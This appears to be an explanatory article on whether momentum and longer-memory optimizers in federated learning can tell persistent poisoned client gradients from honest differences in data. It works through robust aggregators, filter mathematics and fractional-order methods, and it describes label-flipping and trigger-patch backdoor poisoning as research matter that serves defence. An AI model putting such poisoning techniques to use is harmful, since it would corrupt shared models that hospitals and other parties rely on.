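# Can temporal averaging in federated optimizers tell persistent poisoned gradients from honest ones?

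## What is federated training, and what counts as a poisoned gradient?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the model should change and sends only that change, its update, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model back. Because the server never inspects the data, it can't easily detect when a client's updates harm the model, whether by design or by mistake. Deliberate harm of this kind is usually called poisoning. Many training algorithms also average updates over time, which smooths out fluctuations while keeping persistent trends. Some researchers have used this averaging to protect against poisoning.

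*Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (Brull, Aguti and colleagues, 2025) describes a small real-world example of federated training. The researchers built a classifier for a group of rare muscle diseases, the collagen VI-related dystrophies, using microscope images of 90 patients at two sites, the US National Institutes of Health and University College London. The joint model reached an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.82, compared with 0.75 and 0.58 for the models each site trained alone. The test set held only 24 images, so these scores give only a rough estimate of the gain. The sites also used different microscopes, and the researchers acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

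Now suppose two more hospitals join. The first treats many patients with an uncommon type of mutation that the other sites rarely see. The second has similar images, but its database records these patients under the wrong type, either through a coding error or because someone tampered with it. In every round, the first hospital's updates push the model toward one reading of these images, and the second's push it toward another. Both sets of updates differ from those of the other sites. The server should keep the first hospital's updates and discard the second's, but it has neither the images nor the genetic tests. Can averaging over time help it choose? The problem can arise without malice. *Federated Learning in Endodontics* warns that specialists reading the same kind of X-ray disagree even within one institution, and that this inconsistency can bias a federated model.

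### A round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each selected client splits its data into small batches. For each batch in turn, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and moves the model a small step the opposite way. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. After a set number of passes over its data, the client returns the resulting model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by its client's number of examples, and starts the next round from that average.

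A client with 600 examples that uses batches of 50 and makes 20 passes takes 240 steps before it reports back. At the other extreme, a client computes a single gradient over all its data and takes one step. In that case, each update is a gradient times the step size, so averaging the models amounts to averaging the gradients.

Local SGD is the general name for letting clients take several steps between averages. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analysed it for smooth, bowl-shaped losses. If clients average after every step, the method is ordinary SGD with a larger batch; if they average only once, at the end, it is one-shot averaging. Stich proved that between these extremes, clients can cut the number of averaging rounds by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps and still converge at the same rate per gradient. In this analysis, all clients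 draw from the same pool of examples, which is not true of federated clients. McMahan and colleagues stress that any one phone's data reflect one person's habits and will not represent the population.

The data stay where they are mostly for privacy, and sometimes because of their size. As a result, the server cannot check the participants' work. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) observes that the other participants cannot verify that an update came from a correct computation on real data. Repeating the computation would require sending the data around, which federated training is meant to avoid. Some systems give the server even less information. In the brain-imaging federation described in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), each site encrypts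 its model parameters and the controller combines them in encrypted form, so it never has to read any one site's contribution.

### Four parts of a gradient

Let f be the average loss over the honest clients, and fᵢ the loss of client i on its own data. At a model x, the gradient that client i sends is a sum of four terms:

gᵢ = ∇f(x) + hᵢ(x) + εᵢ + aᵢ

The common gradient ∇f(x) is the gradient training should follow. The term hᵢ(x) = ∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x) is the client's lasting difference from it, caused by differences between the client's data and other clients' data. The sampling noise εᵢ comes from the batch the client drew. The last term, aᵢ, is whatever an attacker adds, and it is zero for an honest client. If a client sends a vector unrelated to any gradient, aᵢ is that vector minus what the client would have sent honestly.

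The first three terms follow the set-up in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), which assumes that the noise averages to zero and has an expected squared length of at most σ². It also assumes that the squared length of hᵢ, averaged over honest clients, is at most ζ², so ζ measures heterogeneity. Together, these assumptions mean that an honest gradient lies, on average, within a squared distance of σ² + ζ² of the common one. An attacker can hide a poisoned gradient within that spread. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in untargeted attacks, a bad update is easier to spot when honest updates agree closely.

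The two sources of spread behave differently over time. The noise εᵢ changes direction at each step because each step uses a new batch, and a larger batch makes it smaller. The difference hᵢ depends only on the model and the client's data. The data stay the same and the model changes slowly, so hᵢ keeps roughly the same direction for many rounds. As Karimireddy and colleagues point out, larger batches do not reduce this difference between clients. The common gradient also persists, but it shrinks as training approaches the minimum of f, where it is zero. At that minimum, hᵢ is generally not zero unless one model can fit every client's data at once.

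The differences hᵢ sum to zero over all honest clients by definition, so a plain average over all of them removes heterogeneity without temporal averaging. If the server excludes some honest clients as suspicious, the remaining differences no longer cancel, and the model drifts away from the excluded clients' data.

The attack term can follow any schedule. An attacker may change direction in every round or hold one direction throughout. In the example, the first hospital has a large hᵢ and no aᵢ. The second hospital's aᵢ is the gradient on its wrong labels minus the gradient on the right ones. That is also a function of the model and a fixed dataset, so it persists for the same reason that hᵢ does. The server receives only the sum. (When clients take many local steps, the decomposition applies to each step separately, at models that drift apart within the round.)

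### Who counts as an attacker

Theoretical papers mostly use the term "Byzantine clients", which comes from older research on faults in distributed computing. A Byzantine client may send anything, and δ is the fraction of clients that are Byzantine. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) also assumes that the same clients stay Byzantine throughout training and that they know everything the honest clients compute. Few real attackers would know that much, but a defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones.

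The definition doesn't require malice. Blanchard and colleagues list both stalled machines and an uneven distribution of data among the clients as possible causes of Byzantine failure. On that reading, the hospital with rare patients counts as faulty. Later work on uneven data treats such a client as honest and includes its loss in f. Choosing between these treatments means deciding whom the model should serve, and that has to be settled before anyone can judge whether a defence succeeded.

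NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, and model poisoning as controlling the model and its parameters. In federated learning, a client poisons the model by sending malicious updates. In data poisoning, the client can still compute its updates exactly as agreed. The simplest case is label flipping, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes swapping particular labels from shuffling labels at random. Even random shuffling yields a persistent gradient if the attacker shuffles once, because the client then trains on the same wrong labels in every pass.

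Poisoning attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack degrades the model on everything or keeps training from converging, while a targeted attack changes the model's answers only on chosen cases. A backdoor is a targeted attack with a trigger. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to some training images and relabel them, so that the model learns to assign any image with that patch to the attacker's class. NIST considers untargeted attacks usually detectable, since accuracy drops visibly, and adds that in federated training they tend to need a large share of the clients. A backdoor, however, can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs nearly intact.

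Özfatura and colleagues call an attack Byzantine only if it has no trigger, but Karimireddy and colleagues use the term more broadly, so a Byzantine client in their sense could also plant a backdoor.

### Rules for combining updates

Federated averaging combines client updates with a weighted mean. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no weighted sum of updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. If that client knows what the others send, it can compute an update that sets the total to any value it chooses. Robust aggregators replace the mean with a rule that limits this influence.

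- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter of the model separately and keeps the middle one of the clients' values.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers it is the ordinary median.
- Krum selects one client's update. It scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours, (1−δ)n − 2 of them when there are n clients, and picks the update with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates.

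A one-parameter model with five clients is enough to show the effect. The trimmed mean in this table drops the highest and lowest values.

| Values sent | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −19.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the second row, an attacker sent −19.2 to bring the mean to −3, and the median did not change. The third row is harder to judge because the right answer depends on who sent 5.8. If that client is an attacker, the honest average is 1.05, and the median is close to it. If the client is the hospital with rare patients, the right answer is 2.0, which equals the mean but not the median.

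Larger experiments show the same problem. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 clients and no attacker, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every client had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When the clients' data differed, the mean stayed at 98.8%, while Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. With these three robust rules, the classifier learned the most common digits but largely failed to learn the rest.

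No aggregation rule that uses only a single round can fully avoid this difficulty. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. If a fraction δ of clients is Byzantine, this ratio is at least δ/(1−2δ) for every rule, and a finite bound requires an honest majority. The minimum is 1/3 when one client in five is Byzantine and 2 when two in five are. The guaranteed error therefore scales with the variance of the honest updates, which depends on both σ and ζ. Averaging over time can reduce the part due to σ.

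### Where memory can sit

All these rules use information from a single round. A second round would help interpret the 5.8 in the third row of the table, because if it came from an unlucky batch, the same client would probably send a more ordinary value next time. To make that comparison, some part of the system has to store information from earlier rounds. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) says that training has memory when the next update depends on more than the current model and the current batch. It lists averages stored at the client and at the server among the things that carry memory across rounds.

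The first possible place for temporal averaging is the client's own optimizer. With client momentum, each client keeps a running average of its past gradients and sends that average instead of its latest gradient. The server then receives one smoother vector per client and can apply a median or Krum to these vectors. But the server relies on the clients to do the averaging, and a Byzantine client can send something else.

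Server momentum keeps a running average in the server's optimizer, so it doesn't require clients to cooperate. But the server combines the clients' updates into one vector before averaging them over time, so the running average doesn't show which client sent which update.

The server can also keep a separate record of each client, such as a history of its updates or a score for its past behaviour, but it must then recognise the client from one round to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues, in *Learning from History*, suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under another name. Such records conflict with some of the privacy measures that make federated training attractive. McMahan and colleagues count it as an advantage of plain averaging that the server does not need to know where an update came from, so clients could send theirs anonymously. Under encrypted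 aggregation like that of Kurian and colleagues, the server would have no readable updates to record.

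## What does averaging over time do to a gradient?

Momentum is the most common way of averaging gradients over time. The optimizer keeps one stored vector, m. At each step it multiplies m by a number β between 0 and 1 and adds a share 1−β of the newest gradient:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1−β) gₜ

It then moves the model by −η mₜ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Here gₜ is the combined update of round t if the server applies momentum, or a single client's gradient if the client does. The algebra is the same in both cases and determines much of what momentum can do about poisoning.

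### Constant inputs and changing ones

To see which gradients m contains, replace mₜ₋₁ by its own formula, then mₜ₋₂, and so on. If m starts at zero, this gives

mₜ = (1−β)(gₜ + β gₜ₋₁ + β² gₜ₋₂ + …)

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the next 0.081. The ten newest gradients together carry 65% of the weight. With β = 0.99, the newest hundred carry about the same share.

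Suppose first that every gradient equals c. The weights then add up to 1−βᵗ, so mₜ = (1−βᵗ)c. As t grows, βᵗ shrinks to zero and mₜ approaches c. It reaches 90% of c after 22 steps with β = 0.9 and after 230 steps with β = 0.99.

Now suppose that the gradients are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², like sampling noise. Variances of independent terms add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

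Var(m) = (1−β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) s² = (1−β)²/(1−β²) · s² = (1−β)/(1+β) · s²

Momentum therefore keeps 5.3% of the noise variance at β = 0.9 and 0.5% at β = 0.99, the same as a plain average of 19 or 199 gradients. The typical size of the noise is the square root of its variance, so it falls to 23% and 7% of its original value. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues use the rougher variance factor 1−β, which is nearly twice the exact value when β is close to 1.

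An input can also change in a regular way. If it flips between a and −a at every step, the terms in the sum alternate in sign, and m settles into flips of size

(1−β)(1 − β + β² − …) a = (1−β)/(1+β) · a

The same fraction applies here, but to the amplitude. At β = 0.9, a flipping input keeps 5.3% of its size, while random noise keeps 23%. Random noise shrinks less because it sometimes has the same sign for several steps in a row.

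### Momentum as a low-pass filter

The constant input and the flipping input are the two ends of a range. Any sequence of gradients is a sum of waves, some slow and some fast, so it is enough to know what momentum does to each wave. Take a wave that advances by an angle ω per step, written as e^(iωt). Momentum returns the same wave multiplied by some number H. Putting both into the definition gives H = βH e^(−iω) + (1−β), and solving for the size of H gives

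|H(ω)| = (1−β) / √(1 − 2β cos ω + β²)

This frequency response equals 1 for a constant input (ω = 0) and (1−β)/(1+β) for an input that flips sign at every step (ω = π).

| Input | Amplitude kept, β = 0.9 | Amplitude kept, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% |
| One cycle in 1,000 steps | 99.8% | 84.8% |
| One cycle in 100 steps | 85.9% | 15.8% |
| One cycle in 10 steps | 16.8% | 1.6% |
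| Flips at every step | 5.3% | 0.5% |

Engineers call a rule with this pattern a low-pass filter, because it passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. Outside training, *ParetoPilot* (2026) uses this kind of smoothing to steady the guidance of a generative model, and reports unstable trajectories without it.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Performance Analysis of Momentum Method*, derive the same formula and test the filter's effect on ordinary training, without attackers. They trained image classifiers while β rose, fell or stayed fixed. Because the formula assumes a fixed β, they divided training into 300 stages and held β constant within each. A suitable gradual rise gave better accuracy than a fixed β, and a falling β did worse. They conclude that the fast-changing components of the gradient help early in training and do harm late. This is a reason to use momentum whether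 or not anyone is attacking, but it concerns only how fast the gradient changes, and a poisoned gradient that holds its direction belongs in the first row of the table.

An honest gradient may change direction as the model moves. If it completes a cycle in 100 steps, averaging leaves it at 86% of its size with β = 0.9 but only 16% with β = 0.99. A fixed poisoned gradient keeps its full size in both cases, so a longer memory can increase its share of the average.

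Many programs, including the library PyTorch, leave out the factor 1−β and compute m ← βm + g. The weights then add up to 1/(1−β), so the effective step is η/(1−β), as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. At β = 0.9, a constant input comes out at ten times its size and a flipping one at 53% of its size. The ratio between them is still 19, so this form amplifies more without separating slow inputs from fast ones any better.

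### Honest and poisoned parts of a sum

The definition of momentum only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. If M stands for the whole averaging operation, then M(u + a) = M(u) + M(a) for any two sequences u and a. Mathematicians call such an operation linear. Applied to the four parts of a client's gradient, this gives

M(gᵢ) = M(∇f) + M(hᵢ) + M(εᵢ) + M(aᵢ)

The filter acts on each part of the gradient separately. The sampling noise εᵢ shrinks, and the other three parts pass through to the extent that they persist. Suppose a client's honest gradient is 1, its noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 0.5 at every step. With β = 0.9, the client's average settles around 1.5, with noise of about 0.23. The poison was half the size of the noise before averaging and is about twice its size afterward, which may help a server that looks for it, but the poison is still half the size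 of the honest gradient.

The plain mean over clients is linear too, so if all clients take part in every round and use the same β, the order of the two averages doesn't matter. Client momentum, which averages over time first, and server momentum, which averages over clients first, then have the same effect on the gradients of clients that follow the momentum rule. The order starts to matter when the server replaces the mean with a median or another robust aggregator, since these are not linear.

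The output of M also depends only on its input sequence. If the hospital with rare patients and the hospital with wrong labels send the same numbers in the same order, their averages are identical. The same is true of any nonlinear rule that uses only the sequence. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this form of client momentum and still describes the server's inability to tell honest differences from attacks as a fundamental limitation.

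### Where a single bad gradient goes

Momentum looks more useful against an isolated bad gradient. With β = 0.9, a gradient of 100 adds only 10 to the next update. But it adds 9 to the one after that, then 8.1, and so on. At a constant learning rate, the weights that one gradient receives over time add up to

(1−β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1

so its total direct effect on the model is −η times the gradient, just as it would be without momentum. Of the 100, the optimizer has applied 65 after ten steps and 90 after 22, and in the end it applies all of it. Momentum spreads a bad gradient out without removing any of it.

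The same holds for noise. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) works out a case in which every gradient is a constant plus independent noise. After k steps of plain SGD, the variance of the model's position is k, in units of η²σ². Momentum reduces it by at most 2β/(1−β²), however long training lasts. At β = 0.9 and k = 1,000, the variance is 990.5 instead of 1,000. Although momentum cuts the variance of each update by 95%, it cuts the variance of the final position by only about 1%, because successive updates share the same noise and their errors add up. In the paper's experiments with small learning rates, on image classification and on fine-tuning a language model, momentum brought little benefit.

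Smoothing updates therefore helps most with methods that examine them one at a time, such as robust aggregation. It matters less for the model, which adds all the updates together.

*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how long one spike can affect the average. In a simulation where gradients had a mean of 0.1 and a single value of 10 was inserted, the average with β = 0.9 took about 50 steps to recover. This matches the formula, in which the spike immediately adds 1 to the average, ten times the normal level, and still adds 0.005 fifty steps later.

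An optimizer can discard a bad gradient selectively only if it treats large or unusual values differently from ordinary ones, which a linear rule cannot do. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues note that a server combining clients' gradients could cancel a Byzantine client by giving it a weight of zero, but would first have to identify it. Clipping, which cuts any value above a limit down to that limit, does not require identifying the bad gradients first, and neither does a running median, which replaces each gradient with the middle one of the last few.

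Suppose the honest gradient is 1 at every step. An attacker can add either 50 to one gradient or 0.5 to each of 100 gradients. The table gives the total extra movement of the model, in units of η, assuming the attack does not change the honest gradients.

| Rule | 50 added once | 0.5 added 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 50 | 50 |
| Momentum, any β below 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Clipping at 2 | 1 | 50 |
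| Median of the last five | 0 | 50 |

Clipping and the median nearly eliminate the isolated attack but have no effect on the persistent one. They can also suppress honest gradients. If an honest client sees its rare patients in only one batch out of twenty, its gradient might be 0 nineteen times and 20 once. The mean is 1, which is correct, but the running median is always 0. Huang and colleagues scale spikes down instead of deleting them because a spike's direction may contain useful information. They also reset the stored average at regular intervals, which discards whatever part of each gradient the optimizer has not yet applied. A gradient's weights over time then no longer sum to one, but the resets discard honest and bad gradients alike.

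The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, first averages the gradients, then divides the result by the root of a running average of squared gradients. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) analyzes how this procedure handles a single spike of size M. The spike enters the gradient average at a size proportional to M. If it decays faster in the divisor than in the gradient average, what remains produces an update that grows with M. At Adam's usual settings, the spike decays more slowly in the divisor, and the update stays bounded. Dividing each gradient before averaging avoids the problem. In LaProp, which uses this order, no single gradient can enter the average at a size above 1/√(1−β₂), where β₂ controls how slowly the divisor's running average decays. For β₂ = 0.999, the limit is about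 32, however large the spike.

### A constant push on a simple loss

So far the gradients have been fixed numbers. In training they depend on the model, and the simplest example has one parameter x and the loss ½x². The gradient is x, and the minimum is at 0. Let nine clients have this loss. The tenth has data that pull the model toward −5, so its loss is ½(x+5)² and its gradient is x+5. The mean over the ten clients is

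(9x + x + 5)/10 = x + 0.5

The server thus receives the gradient of the nine clients plus a constant bias of 0.5. With momentum, training follows

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1−β)(xₜ₋₁ + 0.5),  xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − η mₜ

Training has settled when x no longer changes, which requires m = 0. The first equation then becomes 0 = (1−β)(x + 0.5), so x = −0.5 regardless of β and η. A longer memory changes only how x gets there. With η = 0.1, the distance to −0.5 shrinks by 10% per step without momentum. With β = 0.9, the model swings back and forth around −0.5, and the swings shrink by about 5% per step. With β = 0.99, they shrink by about 0.5% per step.

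The calculation requires that training settles at all. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, give the condition for a quadratic loss of curvature λ, which is 1 here:

ηλ(1−β)/(1+β) < 2

Any learning rate below 2 satisfies the condition for every β from 0 up to 1. A larger learning rate needs a larger β; at β = 0.9 the limit is 38. The factor (1−β)/(1+β) is the filter's response to an input that flips sign every step. It appears in the condition because too high a learning rate makes x overshoot the minimum in alternate directions, and momentum damps that motion. Momentum does not damp the bias, because the bias never changes sign.

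Adding sampling noise to the example makes x scatter around −0.5. If the noise in the combined gradient has a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.1, the standard deviation of x is 0.229 without momentum and 0.224 with β = 0.9. Momentum doesn't move the centre, and it hardly changes the scatter, as the result of Wang and colleagues would suggest. A smaller learning rate would reduce the scatter but wouldn't move the centre either.

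The right answer depends on who sent the update, as it did for the value of 5.8 in the earlier five-client example. It is 0 if someone tampered with the tenth client's data and −0.5 if the data are genuine.

### When the learning rate or the honest gradients change

The rule that each gradient's weights sum to one holds only for a constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls tenfold just after a bad gradient arrives, and β = 0.99, the optimizer applies 1% of that gradient at the old rate and 99% at the new one. The total is about 11% of what plain SGD would have applied. If the learning rate rises instead, as it often does early in training, the total exceeds 100%. Neither effect distinguishes bad gradients from honest ones, since an honest gradient computed at the same step shrinks or grows by the same factor.

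The honest gradients also change once the model has moved. In the quadratic example without momentum, a single bad gradient of 100 moves x from 0 to −10 when η = 0.1. The honest gradient there is −10, so x then moves back toward 0 by a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, and the effect of the attack fades. By contrast, the constant bias is present at every step, so x moves until the honest gradient is −0.5 and cancels the bias, and x stays there.

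How far a bias moves the model depends on the curvature. For the loss ½λx², a gradient bias of 0.5 shifts the resting point to −0.5/λ, which is −50 when λ = 0.01. The same bias does much more damage in directions where the honest loss is nearly flat, because the honest gradients there stay small until the model has moved far.

Recovery from even one bad gradient is less certain in neural networks, whose losses are not quadratic. When Huang and colleagues set the gradient spikes to zero while training a 60-million-parameter language model, the finished model predicted text better, so ordinary training had not fully repaired the harm from the spikes. The stability condition is also only a guide. It requires a quantity to stay below a limit, but in the networks that Lee and Lee trained, that quantity ranged from 0.79 to 21 times the limit, depending on the optimizer and the learning rate.

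Finally, the average becomes out of date as the model moves. The gradients in m have an average age of β/(1−β) steps, which is 9 steps at β = 0.9 and 99 at β = 0.99. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on both the variance and the error from outdated gradients. As β approaches 1, the contribution of sampling noise to the variance goes to zero, but the bound on the error from outdated gradients grows without limit. This delay causes error whenever the honest gradient changes, but not for a poisoned gradient that an attacker keeps constant, because its old and new values are the same.

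## Do rules with longer memory discriminate any better?

Momentum shrinks the weight of old gradients exponentially, but some optimizers keep them in use for much longer. In *Fractional Order Federated Learning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and Chen (2026) propose one such rule for federated training, Fractional-Order Federated Averaging (FOFedAvg), and claim that its long memory preserves signals from minority groups. FOFedAvg borrows from fractional calculus, which extends differentiation to non-integer orders. A fractional derivative depends on a whole stretch of a function, whereas an ordinary derivative depends only on how the function behaves at one point.

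In FOFedAvg the server combines models exactly as in federated averaging. Only the client's local step changes:

x ← x − μₜ · (‖Δx‖ + δ₀)^(1−α) / Γ(2−α) · g

g is the gradient on the current batch, ‖Δx‖ is the size of the last change in the parameters, and μₜ is a learning rate that falls over time. The constant δ₀, usually 0.00001, keeps the step from vanishing when the model has barely moved. The fractional order α lies between 0 and 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and Γ(2−α) stays between 0.88 and 1. At α = 1 the whole factor equals 1, so the client runs ordinary SGD with a falling learning rate.

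Partohaghighi and colleagues interpret this step as a weighted average of past gradients, in which the gradient from j steps ago has a weight proportional to (j+1)^−(1+α). These power-law weights shrink much more slowly than exponential ones. They argue that if a rare disease appears consistently at some clients, its gradients will keep influencing training instead of being overwritten by majority data.

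An appendix section, "Outlier Gradients vs Underrepresented Data", concludes that FOFedAvg cannot distinguish gradients produced by rare data from those caused by outliers or corrupted samples. It describes the mechanism as "agnostic" to where a gradient comes from. Isolated outliers fade, but harmful gradients that persist in a minority direction spread just as informative ones do. Any temporal average would have this limitation, since rare honest data and poison can produce identical updates. However, the formula above does not average past gradients, and its effect on poison depends on which description one follows.

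### The rule as implemented

The factor multiplying g is a single positive number, so each step points exactly opposite the current gradient, as in SGD. Another part of the same appendix states that the factor changes only the magnitude. Suppose a hospital's current batch contains no rare patients. A true average would still include gradients from earlier batches that had some, but FOFedAvg multiplies only the current gradient, to which those patients contributed nothing. Over a whole round, the factor can change the direction of the client's total update somewhat, because it weights some steps more than others, but those weights depend on how far the model has moved.

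With α = 0.5, and ignoring δ₀, the factor takes these values:

| Last parameter change | Factor on the current gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.26 |

Large recent movement therefore enlarges the next step. The paper suggests in one place that the factor tempers strongly biased local steps, and in another that large changes lead to more aggressive steps. The formula supports the second statement.

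This can favour persistent gradients. In the paper's algorithm, the client measures how far its model has moved since the previous round. Suppose it has taken 100 local steps of length 0.1 in that time. If all the steps went in the same direction, the model has moved a distance of 10 and the factor is 3.6. If they went in random directions, it has typically moved about 1 and the factor is 1.1. A client that trains on wrong labels gets the larger factor if those labels push its model steadily in one direction, and so does a client with rare patients.

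Elsewhere the paper measures the change between consecutive local steps, and it bases its argument for long memory on this version. The last change depended on the gradient before it and on the change before that, so some history does survive. Taking logarithms shows how much. If s is the length of a step and c stands for μ/Γ(2−α), then, again ignoring δ₀,

log sₜ₊₁ = log(c‖gₜ‖) + (1−α) log sₜ

This has the same form as momentum, with 1−α in place of β. The memory decays exponentially and stores only the sizes of past gradients. At α = 0.5, doubling the previous gradient multiplies the current step by 1.41, while doubling the gradient from ten steps ago multiplies it by 1.0007.

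The same equation raises a security concern because it can amplify differences in gradient size. If the gradient and the learning rate stay constant, s settles at (c‖g‖)^(1/α), which at α = 0.5 is the square of c‖g‖. A client whose gradient is persistently ten times as large as another's then ends up taking steps a hundred times as long, compared with ten times as long under plain SGD.

The factor is older than FOFedAvg. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization of the gradient method with fractional order gradient direction*, began with an actual fractional derivative of the loss and found that it misses the minimum. For the loss (x−5)², whose minimum is at 5, their method ended at 5.63 and 6.5 under two standard definitions of the derivative. One of their remedies keeps only the first term of a series for the derivative, which leaves the ordinary gradient multiplied by a power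 of the distance from a reference point. They describe the result as gradient descent with a varying learning rate. Even in the full derivative, the "memory" covered a range of parameter values, not earlier training steps.

### A true power-law average

An optimizer could store past gradients and average them with the weights that Partohaghighi and colleagues describe. At α = 0.5, with the weights normalized to sum to one, the newest gradient gets 38% of the weight and the ten newest together get 76%. Gradients at least 100 steps old get 7.6%, compared with 0.003% under momentum at β = 0.9.

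The power-law average has a longer memory than momentum but removes less noise. The variance that remains is the sum of the squared weights, which is 17.6% of the original, compared with 5.3% for momentum. Momentum with β = 0.7 would leave about as much noise, but its gradients would have an average age of only 2.3 steps. The power-law average smooths poorly because it puts so much weight on the newest gradient, and it still forgets slowly because the rest of the weight is spread far back. It also softens an isolated attack less, since a single bad gradient of 100 adds 38 to the next update, compared with 10 for momentum.

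The power-law average passes a constant gradient through at full size, as momentum does, but the gradient's influence fades much more slowly once it stops. If a hospital with rare patients drops out after taking part for a very long time, its contribution to the running average falls to 1% of its former level after 44 steps with momentum, but only after about 5,900 steps with the power-law average. Partohaghighi and colleagues want this persistence for minority data, but the contribution of an attacker who drops out after an equally long attack fades just as slowly.

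*Fast and Scalable Caputo Fractional Gradient Descent via Perturbation-Preserving Memory Compression* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes an optimizer that sums past gradients. Its weights are all positive and decay roughly as k^−α, where k is a gradient's age. This is slower than FOFedAvg's (j+1)^−(1+α), and slow enough that the total weight grows without limit. With α = 0.5 and a time step of 1, a constant gradient enters the update at 11 times its size after 100 steps and 113 times after 10,000. By then, 90% of the weight is on gradients older than the newest 100. Since the rule is linear, it amplifies a constant poisoned gradient and a constant honest one by the same factor.

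Storing every past gradient takes a lot of memory, so Lee and colleagues also approximate the power law by a sum of several exponential averages. Another optimizer, AdEMAMix, uses just two. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) point out in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* that a single exponential average cannot give both high weight to the latest gradients and noticeable weight to very old ones. They add a second, slower average, often with β = 0.9999, to the usual fast one and multiply the slow average by a number between 4 and 10. With this β, half of the slow average's weight lies on gradients more than about 6,900 steps old. In ordinary training, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens (pieces of text) performed about as well as one trained with a standard optimizer on 197 billion.

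AdEMAMix shows that an optimizer can have a long memory without adding noise. With β = 0.9 for the fast average and a multiplier of 5 for the slow one, the combination reduces the noise variance, relative to the squared size of a constant gradient, to 0.15% of its original value. Persistent poisoned gradients and persistent honest differences would both stand out more clearly from the noise. Pagliardini and colleagues also found that models trained this way forget their training data more slowly, which is useful if the data are correct but would presumably preserve the effect of poisoned data too.

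The average age of the gradients is also a poor guide to how such a rule performs. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) reports a speed test of Muon, another neural-network optimizer. Replacing its single exponential average with a mixture of a fast and a slow one cut the steps needed to reach a target from 2,690 to 2,635. Lengthening the single average to match the mixture's mean memory of 30 steps raised the number to 2,775. The shape of the memory can therefore affect training speed, but any average whose weights add up to one passes a constant gradient in full.

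### A true fractional derivative

Partohaghighi and colleagues support their power-law interpretation by comparing it with the Grünwald–Letnikov derivative, a standard way to compute a fractional derivative from a series of past values. At α = 0.5 and a step of 1, its weights are

1, −0.5, −0.125, −0.0625, −0.039, …

The weights shrink in size roughly as k^−(1+α), which matches the exponent in the paper's average. But all the weights after the first are negative, so the rule subtracts old gradients from the new one. Over an infinite history, the weights add up to zero.

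A constant gradient therefore fades over time. *Performance Analysis of Fractional Learning Algorithms* (Wahab, Khan and colleagues, 2021) gives the fractional derivative of a constant 1, under a closely related definition, as t^−α/Γ(1−α). At α = 0.5, 5.6% of the gradient remains after 100 steps and 0.6% after 10,000. The Caputo derivative, which Partohaghighi and colleagues start from, is zero for any constant.

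The table shows the share of each input's amplitude that each of the three rules keeps in the long run, with α = 0.5 for both power-law rules.

| Input | Momentum, β = 0.9 | Power-law average | Fractional derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One cycle in 1,000 steps | 99.8% | 93% | 8% |
| One cycle in 100 steps | 86% | 79% | 25% |
| One cycle in 10 steps | 17% | 48% | 79% |
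| Flips at every step | 5% | 29% | 141% |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 23% | 42% | 113% |

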